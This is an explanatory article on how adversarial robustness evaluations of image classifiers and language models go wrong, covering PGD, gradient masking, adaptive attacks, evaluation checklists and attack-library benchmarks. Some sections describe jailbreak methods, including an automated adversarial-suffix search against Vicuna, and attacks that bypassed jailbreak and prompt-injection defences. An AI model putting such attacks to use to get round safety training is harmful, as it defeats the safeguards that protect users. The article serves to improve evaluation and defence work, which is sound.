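# Automated checks for adversarial robustness evaluations

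## What a robustness evaluation measures and how it goes wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model fail. A model's adversarial robustness is its ability to answer correctly on such inputs. To measure it, researchers attack the model and report how often it still answers correctly. A weak or misconfigured attack finds few failures, so the model looks more robust than it is. Written guidance on avoiding this mistake has existed since at least 2018, and several groups have tried to automate parts of it.

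In a much-reproduced example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved every input value of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007. This change is the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image and too small to see. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, had labelled the original "panda" but labelled the altered version "gibbon" (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

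Language models have adversarial examples too. Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, and an input that makes the model comply anyway is a jailbreak. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automated search for a string of tokens (word fragments) to append to a forbidden request. The search raised the probability that the reply would open with an agreement such as "Sure, here is", after which the model usually went on to answer. The attack elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna, an open chat model.

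Results like these mean little without a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. For images, capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation budget ε, the largest allowed change to an input, measured in a stated norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits the change to any single pixel value, and under the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, the usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 when pixel values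 run from 0 to 1. Text has no equally natural measure of a small change, so threat models for language models tend to limit the number of tokens the attacker controls, or set no limit.

Two numbers then summarise the outcome. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. For classifiers, the two need not add up to 100%, because their denominators differ. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) computes ASR over the inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack, and robust accuracy over the full test set. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 360 of those. ASR is 40% (360/900), and robust accuracy is 54% (540/1,000).

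Both numbers take the worst case over perturbations but an average over inputs, and the average can hide much higher vulnerability in a small group of inputs. Jung and Szyller relabelled 1% of a training set, choosing images near a decision boundary, and trained a defended model on the result. Of the relabelled images that the model had learned, an attack within the usual budget could push 91% back to their original class. The ordinary ASR on the same model was 37%.

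For language models, measuring ASR also requires a judge to decide whether each attack succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR as the fraction of attacks judged successful, where the judge may be a person, a list of forbidden phrases or another language model. ASRs from two studies can measure different things, for instance when one study counts single attempts and the other counts the best of several.

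### The attack as an optimisation problem

For a classifier f, an input x with true label y, and a loss L that grows as the model's answer gets worse, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d .$$

The first constraint is the budget. The second keeps the result a valid image, with all d pixel values between 0 and 1. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss for the chosen label.

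Zou and colleagues' jailbreak search also minimises a loss, the negative log-probability of the agreeing phrase, over all possible suffixes. But a suffix is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the search cannot take a small step in a promising direction. Their algorithm uses gradients only to shortlist token replacements, then tries a random selection from the shortlist and keeps the best.

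Images do allow small steps, and the standard attack on them is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established it as the reference method. Its ℓ∞ form runs as follows.

1. Starting point: set x₀ to the original input x, or to a random point within the budget around it.
2. Loss: compute L(f(xᵢ), y) and its gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
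3. Step size: move every pixel value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Projection: clip the result so that it lies within ε of x and remains a valid image. This gives xᵢ₊₁.
5. Number of steps: repeat lines 2 to 4 N times.
6. Returned point: hand back one of the points visited as the candidate adversarial example.

Lines 2 to 4 make up a single formula, in which Π stands for the projection:

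$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f(x_i),y))\big).$$

With one step of size ε from the original input, PGD reduces to the method that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda.

Each line can go wrong. An attack run from a single starting point may get stuck before it finds an adversarial example. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a few restarts are enough on networks like theirs. This may not hold for a network with an unusual defence.

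The loss can fail in two ways. It may be a poor proxy for attack success, so that even the input that maximises it is not misclassified, or the attacker may compute it on the wrong model. If the attack code leaves out a component of the defence, PGD is attacking a surrogate, and the points it finds may not work on the real target. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists this mismatch as one of six failures, which it ties to particular steps of a general gradient attack.

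An attack's step size must suit its number of steps. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined a defence called Ensemble Diversity, whose inventors had run attacks for 10 steps of size ε/10. These steps add up to ε, so an attack that starts at the original image can reach the edge of the allowed region in a given pixel only if all ten push that pixel the same way. Tripling the step size cut robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 26%. Raising the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%, and three repetitions per image cut it to 7%. A different attack, published after the defence, succeeded on the remaining images. Most of the drop in accuracy came from changing the settings of an attack that the original evaluation had already used.

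The choice of which point to return matters because a search can cross into a wrong class and then leave it. When that happens, an implementation that returns the last point will report a failure where one that returns the best point reports a success. Unlike the other faults, a projection that lets points outside the budget makes the attack look stronger than it is.

### Why a failed attack proves little

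Anyone can verify a successful attack on an image by checking that the perturbation fits the budget and the model's label is wrong. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed it. The true robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Since an attack can miss adversarial examples but any it finds are real, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Nearly every mistake in the attack raises the measured figure further, making the defence look more robust than it is.

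An evaluator who combines attacks should therefore count an input as robust only if it survives all of them. Adding an attack can then only tighten the bound.

A lower bound on robust accuracy would limit how much further stronger attacks could reduce it. Certified defences supply one by proving, for individual inputs, that no allowed perturbation changes the answer, but the gap between this bound and the accuracy measured under attack can be very wide. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) reports a text classifier whose robust accuracy was at least 0% according to certificates and at most about 50% according to attacks. For randomised smoothing, a common certification method, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that the guaranteed region is typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice. Most evaluations therefore still rely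 on attacks.

*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) ran two existing text attacks, ARCA and GBDA, against Vicuna, and neither made it produce toxic text in more than 8% of cases. This could have meant either that Vicuna was robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, the paper tested the attacks on an older model, GPT-2, using problems that a brute-force search had already solved. ARCA solved 11.1% of these and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens, ARCA reached only 30.6%. The low success rate against Vicuna was therefore no evidence that it was safe. A month later, Zou and colleagues published the suffix search that obtained 99 of 100 behaviours from Vicuna, though on a different set of targets.

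The one-sided bound is somewhat weaker for language models because the judge can err in either direction. In the toxicity experiments, the automatic check looked for listed words, so it counted a reply in which Vicuna swore at the user and then said it was joking as a successful attack. The measured ASR can therefore be too high because the judge is lenient, as well as too low because the attack is weak.

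### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

PGD relies on useful gradients to find adversarial examples. Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples, and it can arise by accident. Tramèr and colleagues examined one defence that passed its output through log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y but made the computed gradients numerically unstable. The original evaluation had reported 57% accuracy at ε = 0.031. Accuracy fell to 5% when they removed the brittle operations and used a better attack objective.

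*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. It distinguishes three sources: operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Standard remedies exist for the first two.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the model unchanged when computing its output, but replaces a component without a useful gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the component only cleans up the image, so that its output resembles its input, the identity function is often a good enough approximation.

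Expectation over Transformation (EoT) averages the loss, and hence the gradient, over many random draws, so that the attack follows the typical behaviour of a randomised model. One of the defences in the 2018 study resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that averaging over more of the randomness was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero with EoT.

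Choosing between these remedies requires knowing how the defence works. An adaptive attack is one designed with that knowledge, against the particular defence being evaluated. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, explains the need for adaptive attacks with a toy cipher. Suppose a cipher shifts each letter by 13 places, and the known attack shifts them back by 13. A new cipher that shifts by 14 defeats the known attack but is no more secure.

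### Two rounds of broken defences

In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The study's attacks broke six of these completely, reducing their accuracies to between 0% and 9%, and partially broke the seventh. The two defences whose claims held up both trained the network on adversarial examples. Their accuracies were modest, at 47% for one (ε = 0.031) and 15% for the other (ε = 0.015).

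By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the proportion of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. That year, they used existing techniques to re-evaluate thirteen defences published at the main conferences and found all thirteen less robust than reported. One defence's accuracy under attack dropped from 50% to 0.16%. Another's dropped from 57% to 43.9%, about the level of the same model without the defence. They describe almost all of the original evaluations as adaptive, although their own case notes record no explicit adaptive analysis for three. The original attacks were intended to be adaptive, but they were reused from earlier defences, aimed at the wrong loss or stopped too early.

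The same pattern has since appeared with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and related attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original evaluations had found success rates near zero. Many such defences are tested only against a fixed list of old attack prompts, and Nasr and colleagues consider current evaluation practice worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

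Evaluations kept failing even though good advice and good attacks were available. Pintor and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of applying the guidelines, and in particular to the lack of automatic tools for testing and debugging an attack. Automated checks try to fill that gap by flagging an evaluation whose attack was too weak or wrongly set up, before anyone relies on the result. How much they can do is disputed. Tramèr and colleagues conclude from their thirteen cases that "adaptive attacks cannot be automated". A program can detect that the loss was still rising when PGD stopped after ten steps, but it is harder to automate working out which part of an unfamiliar defence to attack.

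## Which published recommendations a program can test

Carlini published his 2018 recommendations as a web page, which he now marks as out of date. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini et al., 2019) replaces them. It has 25 headings, most with several sub-items. Neglecting any of the first nine can invalidate a claim of robustness. The next nine concern common pitfalls, and the last seven apply only to some evaluations. Carlini and colleagues included each item because they knew of several broken evaluations whose flaw it would have revealed.

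### The main items

An evaluation should state its threat model and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the model. For example, the defender may keep secret the random numbers generated for each new input, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker can recover it by subtraction.

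The evaluator should then attack adaptively, with access to the whole defence and using a loss function suited to it. Carlini had already written in 2018 that an evaluation that omits only this step from his list is "fundamentally flawed".

Several other items test whether the attack itself works. They rely on results that a sound attack should produce against any model:

- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the ASR. If it does, the attack had not converged.
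- The ASR should never fall as the budget ε grows. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so accuracy should be no better than guessing.
- With no limit on the perturbation, the attack should succeed on every input, if only by replacing it with an image of another class.
- A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. There should therefore be very few inputs on which only the black-box attack succeeds. If there are many, the model is probably masking its gradients.

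Researchers should also release their code and the trained model they evaluated, with a one-line script that runs the whole defence on an input. For their 2018 study, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long re-implementing the defences as attacking them.

### What a program needs to test each item

A program can test some of the published recommendations using files that an evaluation already produces. Testing others requires a new experiment, the written report or a person's judgement.

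| What the test needs | Recommendation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Report the attack's settings | Steps, step size, norm and ε are present, and ε fits the input range |
| Configuration file | Start from random points | Random starts are on, and there are several |
| Run log | Verify convergence | The loss has levelled off by the last step |
| Run log | Approximate components that lack useful gradients | Gradients are neither zero nor undefined |
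| Run log | Report success per input | An input counts as robust only if it survives every attack |
| Extra experiment | Double the number of steps | The ASR does not rise |
| Extra experiment | Vary the budget | The ASR never falls as ε rises |
| Extra experiment | Run an unbounded attack | It succeeds on every input |
| Extra experiment | Compare white-box with black-box attacks | Very few inputs fall only to the black-box attack |
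| Extra experiment | Validate any new attack | It breaks a model known to be vulnerable |
| Written report | State the threat model | Goals, knowledge and capabilities all appear |
| Written report | Give the accuracy without an attack | The figure appears |
| Written report | Release code and models | The links work and the script runs |
| Human judgement | Justify the threat model | Does it describe a realistic attacker? |
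| Human judgement | Attack adaptively | Does the attack fit this defence? |
| Human judgement | Use diverse attacks | Do the attacks differ in ways that matter here? |

Checking the configuration takes almost no computation and catches gross errors. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 255 and ε is 0.031, the attack can hardly change the image. Extra experiments can take far more computation. A budget curve for PGD normally requires a separate attack at every ε, although Carlini and colleagues suggest reducing the work by using binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on each input.

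Some recommendations are only partly testable. A program can confirm that a report states a threat model, but a person has to decide whether the attacker is plausible. A program can also count attacks, but the count doesn't show whether they are diverse. The evaluation of Ensemble Diversity, the defence tested with only ten small steps, used a long list of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that three of them (BIM, PGD and MIM) are so similar that if one fails, the others probably will too.

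### Rules that a weak attack can satisfy

For convergence, the simplest rule is a minimum number of steps, say 100. But 100 steps of size 0.0001 can change a pixel value by at most 0.01, less than a third of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. A program could also require the number of steps times the step size to be at least ε. Ensemble Diversity's original attack meets this second condition exactly, with ten steps of ε/10, and still missed many adversarial examples. A step size of 2ε also meets it, but every step then moves each pixel to one edge of its allowed range, so the search never tries the values in between.

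Raising the minimum number of attack steps does not solve the problem. In 2018, Carlini recommended at least 1,000 steps. The 2019 checklist instead asks evaluators to double the steps and see whether the result changes, which is better because it measures the outcome. But if all the gradients are zero, the attack never moves from its starting point, so doubling the steps changes nothing and the attack passes the test. A program therefore has to check the gradients as well.

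To compare white-box and black-box attacks, a program might require one black-box attack and raise a warning if it succeeds on inputs that the white-box attack could not break. A weak black-box attack would pass this check because it finds nothing new. The k-Winners-Take-All paper relied on a weak attack. Its defence keeps only the k largest activations in each layer, which makes the gradients useless by design. The paper tested the defence with adversarial examples computed on a separately trained copy of the model, and called this the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues explain that such transfer attacks are often weak because two networks with the same architecture can still differ greatly inside. Their own attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations and broke the defence almost completely.

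A stricter rule could require a black-box attack that queries the defended model directly. The evaluation of ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, included two such attacks. Both perform poorly against randomised defences, so their failure was little evidence that ME-Net is robust.

A lenient rule for the budget would require a curve on which accuracy falls as ε rises. The paper that introduced Error Correcting Codes, a defence that combines several networks, included such a curve and cited the fall as evidence that the defence did not mask gradients. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5, where no classifier can do better than guessing. Tramèr and colleagues considered the same curve a clear sign of gradient masking. A program that checked the end of the curve would have caught the mistake, but it could still pass a poor attack. At ε = 0.5 even random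 noise can make an image unrecognisable, so an attack little better than noise may reduce accuracy to chance there while finding almost no adversarial examples at 8/255.

It is even harder to write a rule for whether an attack suits a defence. The checklist includes verifying that adaptive attacks outperform all others. In the evaluation of Mixup Inference, which blends each input with other images and averages the model's outputs, the adaptive attack left accuracy at about 57%, compared with 63.4% for an attack that ignored the defence. But the adaptive attack averaged several perturbations, each produced by an ineffective attack. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the blending step, which removed almost all of the defence's benefit. The original paper had described its adaptive attack in two different ways, and only the source code showed which one the researchers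 had run.

### The argument over turning advice into rules

Carlini and colleagues warn against using their list as a test to pass. They call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient". A completely ineffective defence could satisfy all of them, while some of the strongest known defences, such as the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, do not. In the first item, they tell readers not to follow the list mindlessly. They also expected the common mistakes to change over time, so a fixed set of rules would go out of date.

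Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to choose a loss function for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. They knowingly ignored this advice when they attacked EMPIR, a defence in which three models vote on the answer, and averaged the models' outputs. Accuracy still fell to 1.5%, so a program that enforced the guideline would have rejected an effective attack.

Developers of automated tools reply that written advice has too little effect. Pintor and colleagues, who include Carlini, write that researchers "mostly neglected" the guidelines because they are difficult to apply. As evidence they cite the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, although at least one of these dates from 2018, before the checklist. They compare automated checks to software tests, which catch known bugs but cannot show that a program has none. Their checks, called failure indicators, look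 for warning signs in an attack run. Some repairs are easy to automate, such as making an attack return the best point it found. Pintor and colleagues do not think it is as easy to automate changing the loss to suit a defence, and they note that deciding whether an attack is adaptive remains largely subjective.

Tramèr and colleagues credit the guidelines with a marked rise in adaptive attacks, so calling them neglected would be too strong. Many researchers had tried to follow the advice but had not achieved its purpose. Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, describes researchers arguing at length that their defences did not mask gradients when they did. He blames the difficulty of the work, a shortage of expert reviewers and poor incentives, since researchers who break their own defence have nothing to publish.

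Automated checks could make evaluations easier and give less experienced reviewers something to run. They would do little to change researchers' incentives, and a fixed pass mark might tempt researchers to adjust their settings until the warnings stopped. A warning is therefore more informative than a pass, because it points to a particular fault that someone can investigate, while a pass rules out, at best, the faults the program covers.

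### Guidance for language models

Guidance for language models is newer and less settled. Nasr and colleagues found no common evaluation procedure among the twelve defences they attacked in 2025. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) makes recommendations for every stage of an evaluation, from choosing the test requests to judging the replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives more advice on counting attempts and validating judges. *LLJ Cards* (2026) lists what researchers should report about a language model they use as a judge.

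In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) study prompt injection, a related attack in which an outsider plants instructions in the text a model processes for its user. They recommend testing defences against existing and adaptive attacks, and checking that the model remains generally useful. Under these tests, existing defences did less well than their inventors had reported.

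Much of this carries over from the 2019 checklist, but the tests based on ε do not. Nguyen and colleagues suggest plotting attack success rate (ASR) against the number of attempts, which serves a similar purpose to the budget curve. The main recommendations are sorted below.

| What the test needs | Recommendation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration file | Sample replies as a deployed model would, instead of always taking the most probable token | Beyer and colleagues |
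| Configuration file | Use the full set of test requests, or a predefined subset for preliminary work | Beyer and colleagues |
| Run log | Record the number of attempts and all calls to helper models | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Run log | Exclude attacks that a user could not enter as ordinary text | Beyer and colleagues |
| Extra experiment | Send the unmodified requests with the same number of attempts | Nguyen and colleagues |
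| Extra experiment | Apply more than one judge | Beyer and colleagues |
| Extra experiment | Test whether the defence refuses harmless requests | Beyer and colleagues |
| Written report | Define success, and say whether the ASR counts replies or requests | Nguyen and colleagues |
| Written report | Give the judge's final prompt and exact version | *LLJ Cards* |
| Written report | State the statistical uncertainty | Beyer and colleagues |
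| Human judgement | Check by hand that the judge works on the new attack or defence, for example on 100 replies | Beyer and colleagues |
| Human judgement | Design adaptive attacks | Jia and colleagues |

Software can collect much of the necessary information. PromptSecurity, a framework described in *SoK* (2025), logs prompts, replies, judge decisions, settings, query counts and timestamps. If the model runs locally, researchers can use these records to repeat the evaluation exactly on the same hardware and software. A company may change a hosted model at any time, so the log can only document how the model behaved on a given date.

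A program can also enforce an equal number of attempts, which matters because repetition alone raises the ASR. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

With p = 1%, this rises to about 60% after 90 attempts. A judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way.

Two attacks given the same number of attempts can still use different amounts of computing. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna, one that repeatedly rewrites the request and one, DeepInception, that wraps it in a science-fiction story. When rewriting could draw up to 25 replies per request and DeepInception only one, their ASRs were 64% and 32%, respectively. When both were limited to five replies, rewriting scored 16% and DeepInception 66%. But the change also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, and rewriting still made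 extra calls to revise and assess its prompts. The second comparison would satisfy a rule requiring equal attempts, but it doesn't show which attack achieves more for the same amount of computing.

The choice of judge can matter even more. In the same study, a keyword judge counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. A stricter judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, also scored how specific and convincing the reply was. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu had an ASR of 96.0% with the keyword judge and 2.7% with Qwen3-30B. The researchers inspected 50 of Vicuna's replies, and 31 only translated the request back into English.

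The two judges also disagreed about requests sent without any attack. When Llama 2 received 50 such requests once each, neither judge found a success. After 100 attempts at each request, the ASR was 100% with the keyword judge and 50% with Qwen3-30B. The researchers put it at about 42% from an informal reading. An attack that uses 100 attempts has to beat these figures, not the single-attempt figure of zero.

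Requiring two judges would expose such disagreements, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they may share a bias. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Combining judges into a panel helped, but even the best panels remained sensitive to wording. A program should compare judge and human verdicts on each reply rather than overall ASR, where errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

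Beyer and colleagues want conferences to make good practice mandatory, with separate guidelines for each subfield, because researchers are less likely to take general rules seriously. They also present the case against demanding larger test sets. With its default settings, the suffix search of Zou and colleagues runs the model 256,000 times per request, and 50 requests can be enough to show a large effect. A program could therefore require a confidence interval instead of a minimum number of requests. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. That is too wide to tell two similar defences apart, but narrow enough to distinguish either from one that blocks nearly every attack.

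## Choosing an attack implementation that works

Most evaluators take their attacks from a library instead of writing them. Foolbox, CleverHans, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Torchattacks, the Adversarial Library (AdvLib) and DeepRobust offer ready-made versions of published attacks, and an attack's inventors often release their own code. ART alone has 1.9 million downloads, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page.

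Different libraries' implementations of the same attack can produce very different results. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared many implementations on the same models with the same amount of computation. The table below gives the scores of the PGD implementations on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. A score of 100% means the implementation did as well as the best result from all the attacks combined.

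| Version of PGD | Score in ℓ∞ | Score in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| Torchattacks | 97.8% | 94.9% |
| ART | 96.8% | 93.3% |
| AdvLib | 95.9% | 29.4% |
| Foolbox | 94.6% | 86.4% |

In ℓ∞ the four versions perform almost the same, but in ℓ2 they differ by up to 65 points. DeepRobust's version does well in ℓ∞ (97.9%) but fails in ℓ2, where the model misclassified only 9.5% of the images even with no limit on the perturbation, compared with about 7.6% without any attack.

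Implementations of simple attacks have less room to differ. FGSM, the one-step method from Goodfellow and colleagues, has hardly any settings, and five libraries' versions of it all scored 56.2% in ℓ∞ on an undefended model.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

A fixed-budget attack such as PGD looks for the highest loss within a given ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. Researchers usually describe the first kind by its success rate and the second by its median perturbation size, so the published figures are hard to compare. AttackBench converts both kinds of result into a curve of robust accuracy against ε.

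1. Wrap the model: a wrapper around the model counts each forward pass (computing an output) and each backward pass (computing a gradient). The attack code needs no changes.
2. Limit the computation: each attack gets 2,000 passes per image, enough for 1,000 steps if a step takes one forward and one backward pass. After that, the wrapper returns the correct answer and a gradient of zero, so the attack can make no more progress.
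3. Keep the best sample: the wrapper records the best adversarial example that the attack found, even if the attack's own code would return a later and worse one.
4. Search over ε: a fixed-budget attack has to run several times to find the smallest ε at which it succeeds. AttackBench doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has a lower and an upper limit, then narrows the gap by binary search. Ten runs share the 2,000 passes.
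5. Pool the attacks: for each image, AttackBench takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. Together these form the results of an imaginary best attack.

The score, called local optimality, compares areas under the curves. Let ρ be the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ the smallest budget at which the pooled best attack brings accuracy down to zero. Let A be the area under the tested attack's curve between 0 and ε₀, and A* the area under the pooled curve. Then

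$$\text{local optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\epsilon_0 - A^*}.$$

An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ for every budget, so the area under its curve is ρε₀ and its score is 0. An attack that matches the pooled best on every image scores 1. For example, if a model's accuracy ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 10, then ρε₀ is 9. If the area is 4.2 for the tested attack and 3.0 for the pooled best, the score is (9 − 4.2)/(9 − 3.0) = 0.8. An attack's global optimality is its average score over all the models.

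Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, counting each version separately for each norm it ran in. They used five CIFAR-10 models and four models for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Most of the models had a defence, and one of the defences masks gradients.

The paper and the AttackBench website both report 815 experiments, but the paper's own breakdown adds up to 650, which leaves 165 unexplained. All 102 implementations ran on the five CIFAR-10 models (510 experiments), but only 35 ran on the four ImageNet models, to save computation (140 experiments).

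### The best implementations and the largest gaps

The table shows the attack with the highest global optimality for each norm. The ℓ0 norm counts how many input values change, and the ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes.

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Best on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, original code (98.4%) | σ-zero, original code (99.8%) |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, AdvLib (93.2%) | APGD, original code (98%) |
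| ℓ2 | DDN, AdvLib or Foolbox, level with APGD (92.9%) | DDN, AdvLib or Foolbox (98.6%) |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted APGD, original code (97.6%) | Targeted APGD, AdvLib (99.2%) |

APGD, part of the standard AutoAttack suite, is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Its targeted form tries several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. None of the winning attacks uses a fixed step size, and nearly all the high-ranking ones rescale the gradient so that the distance they move doesn't depend on its raw magnitude. No attack reached 100% on average, so even the best one missed smaller perturbations that another attack found.

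APGD also produced the most striking differences between libraries. In ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version about 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random starting points, which is five by default in ART and one in the original. If every restart runs in full, ART's version uses up its 2,000 passes after about two values of ε instead of ten, and stops before trying smaller ones.

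The low score comes from combining ART's default restarts with AttackBench's search under a fixed budget. It doesn't mean that ART's version would miss more adversarial examples in an ordinary evaluation, where ε is fixed and computation isn't capped. There, extra restarts take more time but can only help.

Restarts may not explain the whole gap either. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, ART's APGD scored 95.8% in ℓ2, close to the original's 97.9%, but only 12% in ℓ1. The original code's ℓ1 result comes from APGD-ℓ1, a later variant designed for that norm, while the tables list ART's version as plain APGD, so the two may differ in algorithm as well as settings.

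*Evaluating the Evaluators*, a follow-up by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), attributes the 90.9% to AdvLib. This seems to be a mistake, because the per-model results in the earlier paper average about 81% for AdvLib and 91% for the original code.

On ImageNet, AdvLib's version of APGD scored 95.9% in ℓ2 and 97% in ℓ∞, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, by default, while AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Logits are the raw class scores that a model computes before turning them into probabilities. DLR divides the gap between the logits of the true class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

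The division makes DLR insensitive to the scale of the logits. Suppose the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 6 and 2. DLR is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5, and it stays at 0.5 if a model multiplies all its logits by ten. But the larger logits bring the probability of the true class so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero at ordinary computer precision, which causes gradient masking.

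The loss is a plausible cause of the ImageNet gap, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The original code and AdvLib had the same difference in default loss on CIFAR-10, yet both scored about 96% to 98% in ℓ∞. The paper also gives conflicting ImageNet figures for the original code in ℓ2. Its list of top attacks groups the code with AdvLib at 95.9%, while the text gives 36.2%. An evaluator can test the loss's effect on a particular model by running one implementation with each loss.

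### Crashes and silent failures

Some implementations fail before finishing. The original code for BB, an attack that starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original image, crashes if any starting image is classified correctly. Torchattacks' DeepFool fails with an indexing error when an image's label number equals the number of classes. Foolbox's FMN goes out of bounds during the projection step in ℓ0, and Torchattacks' FAB crashes in ℓ1 because its code has no case for that norm.

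Torchattacks' APGD failed without a crash to alert the user. On the CIFAR-10 models, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, so it never computed a gradient. Its success rate on the undefended model was 5.2%, which is the share of images the model already misclassified. An evaluator who looked only at robust accuracy would have concluded that the undefended model was almost perfectly robust.

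The published optimality scores do not reveal this failure. For the same runs in ℓ∞, the appendix lists scores between 56% and 66%, although the formula gives zero to an attack that finds nothing. The success rate with unlimited perturbations and the number of passes are more reliable warning signs, and both are easy to collect. Checking that success rate is one of the tests in the 2019 checklist, but AdvLib's weak ℓ2 version of PGD would pass that test because it succeeded on every image once the perturbation was large enough.

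Other implementations work but waste computation. The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) searches for a perturbation that raises another class's logit above the true class's. ART computes the gradients of the two logits separately, although a single backward pass would give the gradient of their difference. On the adversarially trained model from the first table, ART's ℓ2 version used about 1,520 of its 2,000 passes to compute gradients and succeeded on 61% of images, even with no limit on the perturbation. CleverHans's version used equal numbers of forward and backward passes and succeeded on 99%.

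### DEEPSEC, a benchmark built on faulty attacks

Mistakes in a shared platform can affect everyone who relies on it. In 2019, Ling and colleagues published DEEPSEC, which tested 16 attacks against 13 defences using their own re-implementations. Carlini (2019) examined four of the attacks and one defence in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, and found at least one significant flaw in each.

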